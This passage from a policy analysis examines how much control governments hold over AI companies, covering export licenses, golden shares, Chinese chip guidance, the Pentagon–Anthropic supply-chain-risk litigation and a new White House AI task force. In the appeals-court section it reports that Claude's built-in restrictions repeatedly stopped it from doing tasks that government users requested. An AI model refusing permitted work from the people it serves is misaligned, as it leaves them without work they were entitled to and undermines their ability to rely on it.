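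### Export licenses, shareholder rights and Chinese guidance

An export license costs the government little more than staff time, and it can bring in money. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. In December Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent of the revenue. On $10 billion of sales, that would be $2.5 billion, nearly as much as the government obligates each year through contracts that mention AI. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so in January 2026 the administration imposed a 25 percent import tariff that applies to such chips when they pass through the United States on their way to China. The arrangement weakens export controls somewhat, because it gives the government a financial reason to approve sales it might otherwise block.

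Licenses have also helped Washington win promises of Emirati investment in American data centers. But they mainly control who gets chips and give the government little say over what an American lab trains at home.

Shareholder rights could give the government more control. Its Intel stake brings little, but it gained much more when Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025. The government received a "golden share" for free, which lets the president veto some plant closures and other major decisions. A similar share in an AI lab could cover decisions about its security, its foreign customers or the sale of its computing capacity.

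China's government influences which chips companies buy. In August and September 2025, regulators discouraged large technology companies from buying two Nvidia chips designed for the Chinese market, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. Officials also reportedly told data centers with state funding to use Chinese chips. The companies bear most of the burden, because they get slower chips.

This guidance could move more money than the state's own funds. At their pace in the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would spend about $78 billion a year. If guidance shifted a tenth of that to Chinese suppliers, the $7.8 billion would be twice the annual AI portion of the three newest national funds. The shift would build up China's chip industry, but Alibaba and Tencent would keep the chips they bought and use them for competing models.

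### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best test so far of how much control a government can get without paying for it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", while the company ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, after weeks of failed talks, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk (Mayer Brown's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Formal letters followed on March 3. Anthropic was the first American company to receive this designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

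The first version of the ban barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with computing and have defense contracts. If the government had enforced the ban literally, it could have cut off much of a leading lab's compute without spending anything.

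In court, the government's lawyers described a much narrower restriction. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Defense Department. They could also use it under a general license to write software for a military system, unless the department separately told them not to.

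The case went to two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. One lets the government exclude a supplier from potentially all federal contracts, while the other covers only Defense Department contracts. Anthropic (2026) challenged the designation under the first law in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., and the one under the second in a district court in California. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either law, in September 2025.

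Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on August 27, finding that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. She called the official record behind the government's actions "slim" and noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after designating it a supply chain risk, which made little sense if officials feared sabotage. In her view, they had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

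The appeals court reached the opposite result on September 25 in a 2–1 vote. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, explains that the majority relied partly on Claude's built-in restrictions, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract barred using Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI.

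Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Her reading fits the usual meaning of the term, the risk that a supplier or a foreign government might secretly tamper with a product. A practical argument for the majority's reading is that a commander can't make plans that depend on software that might not carry out a lawful order. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a similar case for the Pentagon but accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

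Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but the judges disagreed about the government's motive. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling against the company still stood in mid-November.

The Pentagon's victory gives it the power to exclude a lab from military work, which is much weaker than the power to direct one. The appeals ruling doesn't require Anthropic to remove Claude's restrictions, hand over a model or share its computers. The company's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, or 0.3 percent of the $65 billion it raised in May, after the designation. Excluding Anthropic also meant that the Pentagon had to prepare to move its classified AI work to other suppliers. The threat of exclusion may work better on companies that depend more on government customers. But excluding a leading lab is the opposite of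 what the state would do in a national project, which would bring the leading labs in.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration has mostly asked AI companies for voluntary cooperation. A June 2026 order encouraged developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A memorandum that month directed national security agencies to make sure the AI systems they use are "steerable" and "controllable" (The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026)). The memorandum gives agencies a reason to demand changes from suppliers, but only for systems the government uses.

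On September 29 the White House presented an accord with AI companies, and Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The industry would effectively police itself under the voluntary accord, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

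Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later. Clayton leads it, with three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Vance, Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. David Sacks, who was AI czar until March, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice advise from outside government. The group reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

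The Super Intelligence Force's first task is a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, due by about February 1, 2027. According to Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, the report will also cover how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches. The group will then recommend how agencies can respond better with their existing powers. Under its charter, the group is to plan for AI-enabled threats while preventing "overregulation".

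The task force has no known budget or legal powers of its own. Its members do have considerable power through the agencies they run, including the Pentagon's purchasing and the Federal Trade Commission's enforcement of competition law. A group this senior could coordinate a mobilization if the president wanted one. But Riley's list of members doesn't include the commerce secretary, whose department issues export licenses and holds the government's Intel stake.

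Clayton also rejected a coordinated slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September to allow more time for evaluating new models. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea, but Clayton said no American should think it was a good strategy. For now, the administration is leaving the pace of development to the companies.

### The dispute over the Manhattan Project comparison

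Officials often describe American AI policy as a new Manhattan Project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, nine months before the Genesis Mission began. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She finds one part of the comparison useful, though, because single individuals make enormous decisions about both technologies. Only the president can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of AI companies decide when to release their models. Her goal is to give the government more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, rather than to win a race.

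In a Financial Times column from autumn 2026, the economic historian Adam Tooze argues that the real difference between AI and the nuclear arms race is who pays and who decides. He cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars, or almost $100 billion a year. Much of it went to private contractors, but the Manhattan Project was a model of state industrial policy. AI grew out of search engines and advertising, and technology companies paid for it with their own cash before turning to Wall Street.

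Poneman (2024) pointed out in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that the main developers, investment and intellectual property in AI were private. According to a commentary in the South China Morning Post, the Genesis Mission makes the American state a "mere tenant" where it was once a "sovereign owner". This fairly describes the government's reliance on commercial models, though the Energy Department owns its laboratories and much of the data.

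Others think a mobilization has begun. Malmgren (2026), in *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*, expects the Genesis Mission to start a scientific revolution and sees it as part of an effort to take control of science from the bureaucracy. That effort could change American research a great deal even on a small budget, but controlling research grants doesn't give the government power over companies like OpenAI or Google.

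Benson Pham takes a middle position in Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*. He sees Genesis as official recognition that AGI matters to national power, but says it has no way to bring in private companies on the necessary scale. His main model is the War Production Board, which directed American industry during the Second World War without nationalizing it. He proposes a consortium with a private-sector majority on its board and matching funds from companies and the government.

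Pham's example also shows why control was expensive in the past. The board directed the production of about $185 billion of armaments and supplies, and the government bought the output and financed many of the factories. Companies followed the government's priorities partly because it was their largest customer. AI companies have many private customers, so the government can avoid most of this spending, but it also loses much of the influence that spending gave it.

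Buchanan and Collins write in Foreign Affairs that companies have scaled up AI with little government direction or money. They think this approach is reaching its limits, so the government's role could still grow.

### Does coordination count without pooled compute?

The table applies the definition of a national project and Berg and Ho's spending threshold to the three countries where the case for mobilization looks strongest.

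| Requirement | United States | China | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state starts or controls the project | No, companies choose what to train | Partly, through state funds, telecom companies and guidance | Yes, for the Abu Dhabi campus |
| It pools compute from several companies | No | No, the national platform is a marketplace | No, the campus rents space to competing companies |
| Investment reaches 0.4 percent of GDP | Yes, but almost all of it is private | Roughly, counting public and private data centers | Yes |

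Information sharing, early access to models and joint security rules all fail the pooling test because they leave each lab with the computers it already had.

A looser definition of mobilization, in which a state directs a large share of national resources to AI, doesn't require pooling. The War Production Board would meet this definition because it decided what factories made, even though their owners kept the factories. The United States would meet it today if officials decided which models the large labs trained or how they divided their chips. A voluntary accord and a task force that is still writing its first report fall well short of that level of control.

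China comes closer to state control of AI because its guidance affects what private companies buy. But that guidance covers only part of their spending, and Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu still decide for themselves which models to build.

A government could change course much faster through these powers than through a budget. Congress might take a year to fund a new computing center, while a president could take a day to order that existing data centers be reserved for one lab. Lawsuits would probably follow, and engineers would need time to move data and software. If the lab paid the rent, the order might never appear in a federal budget.
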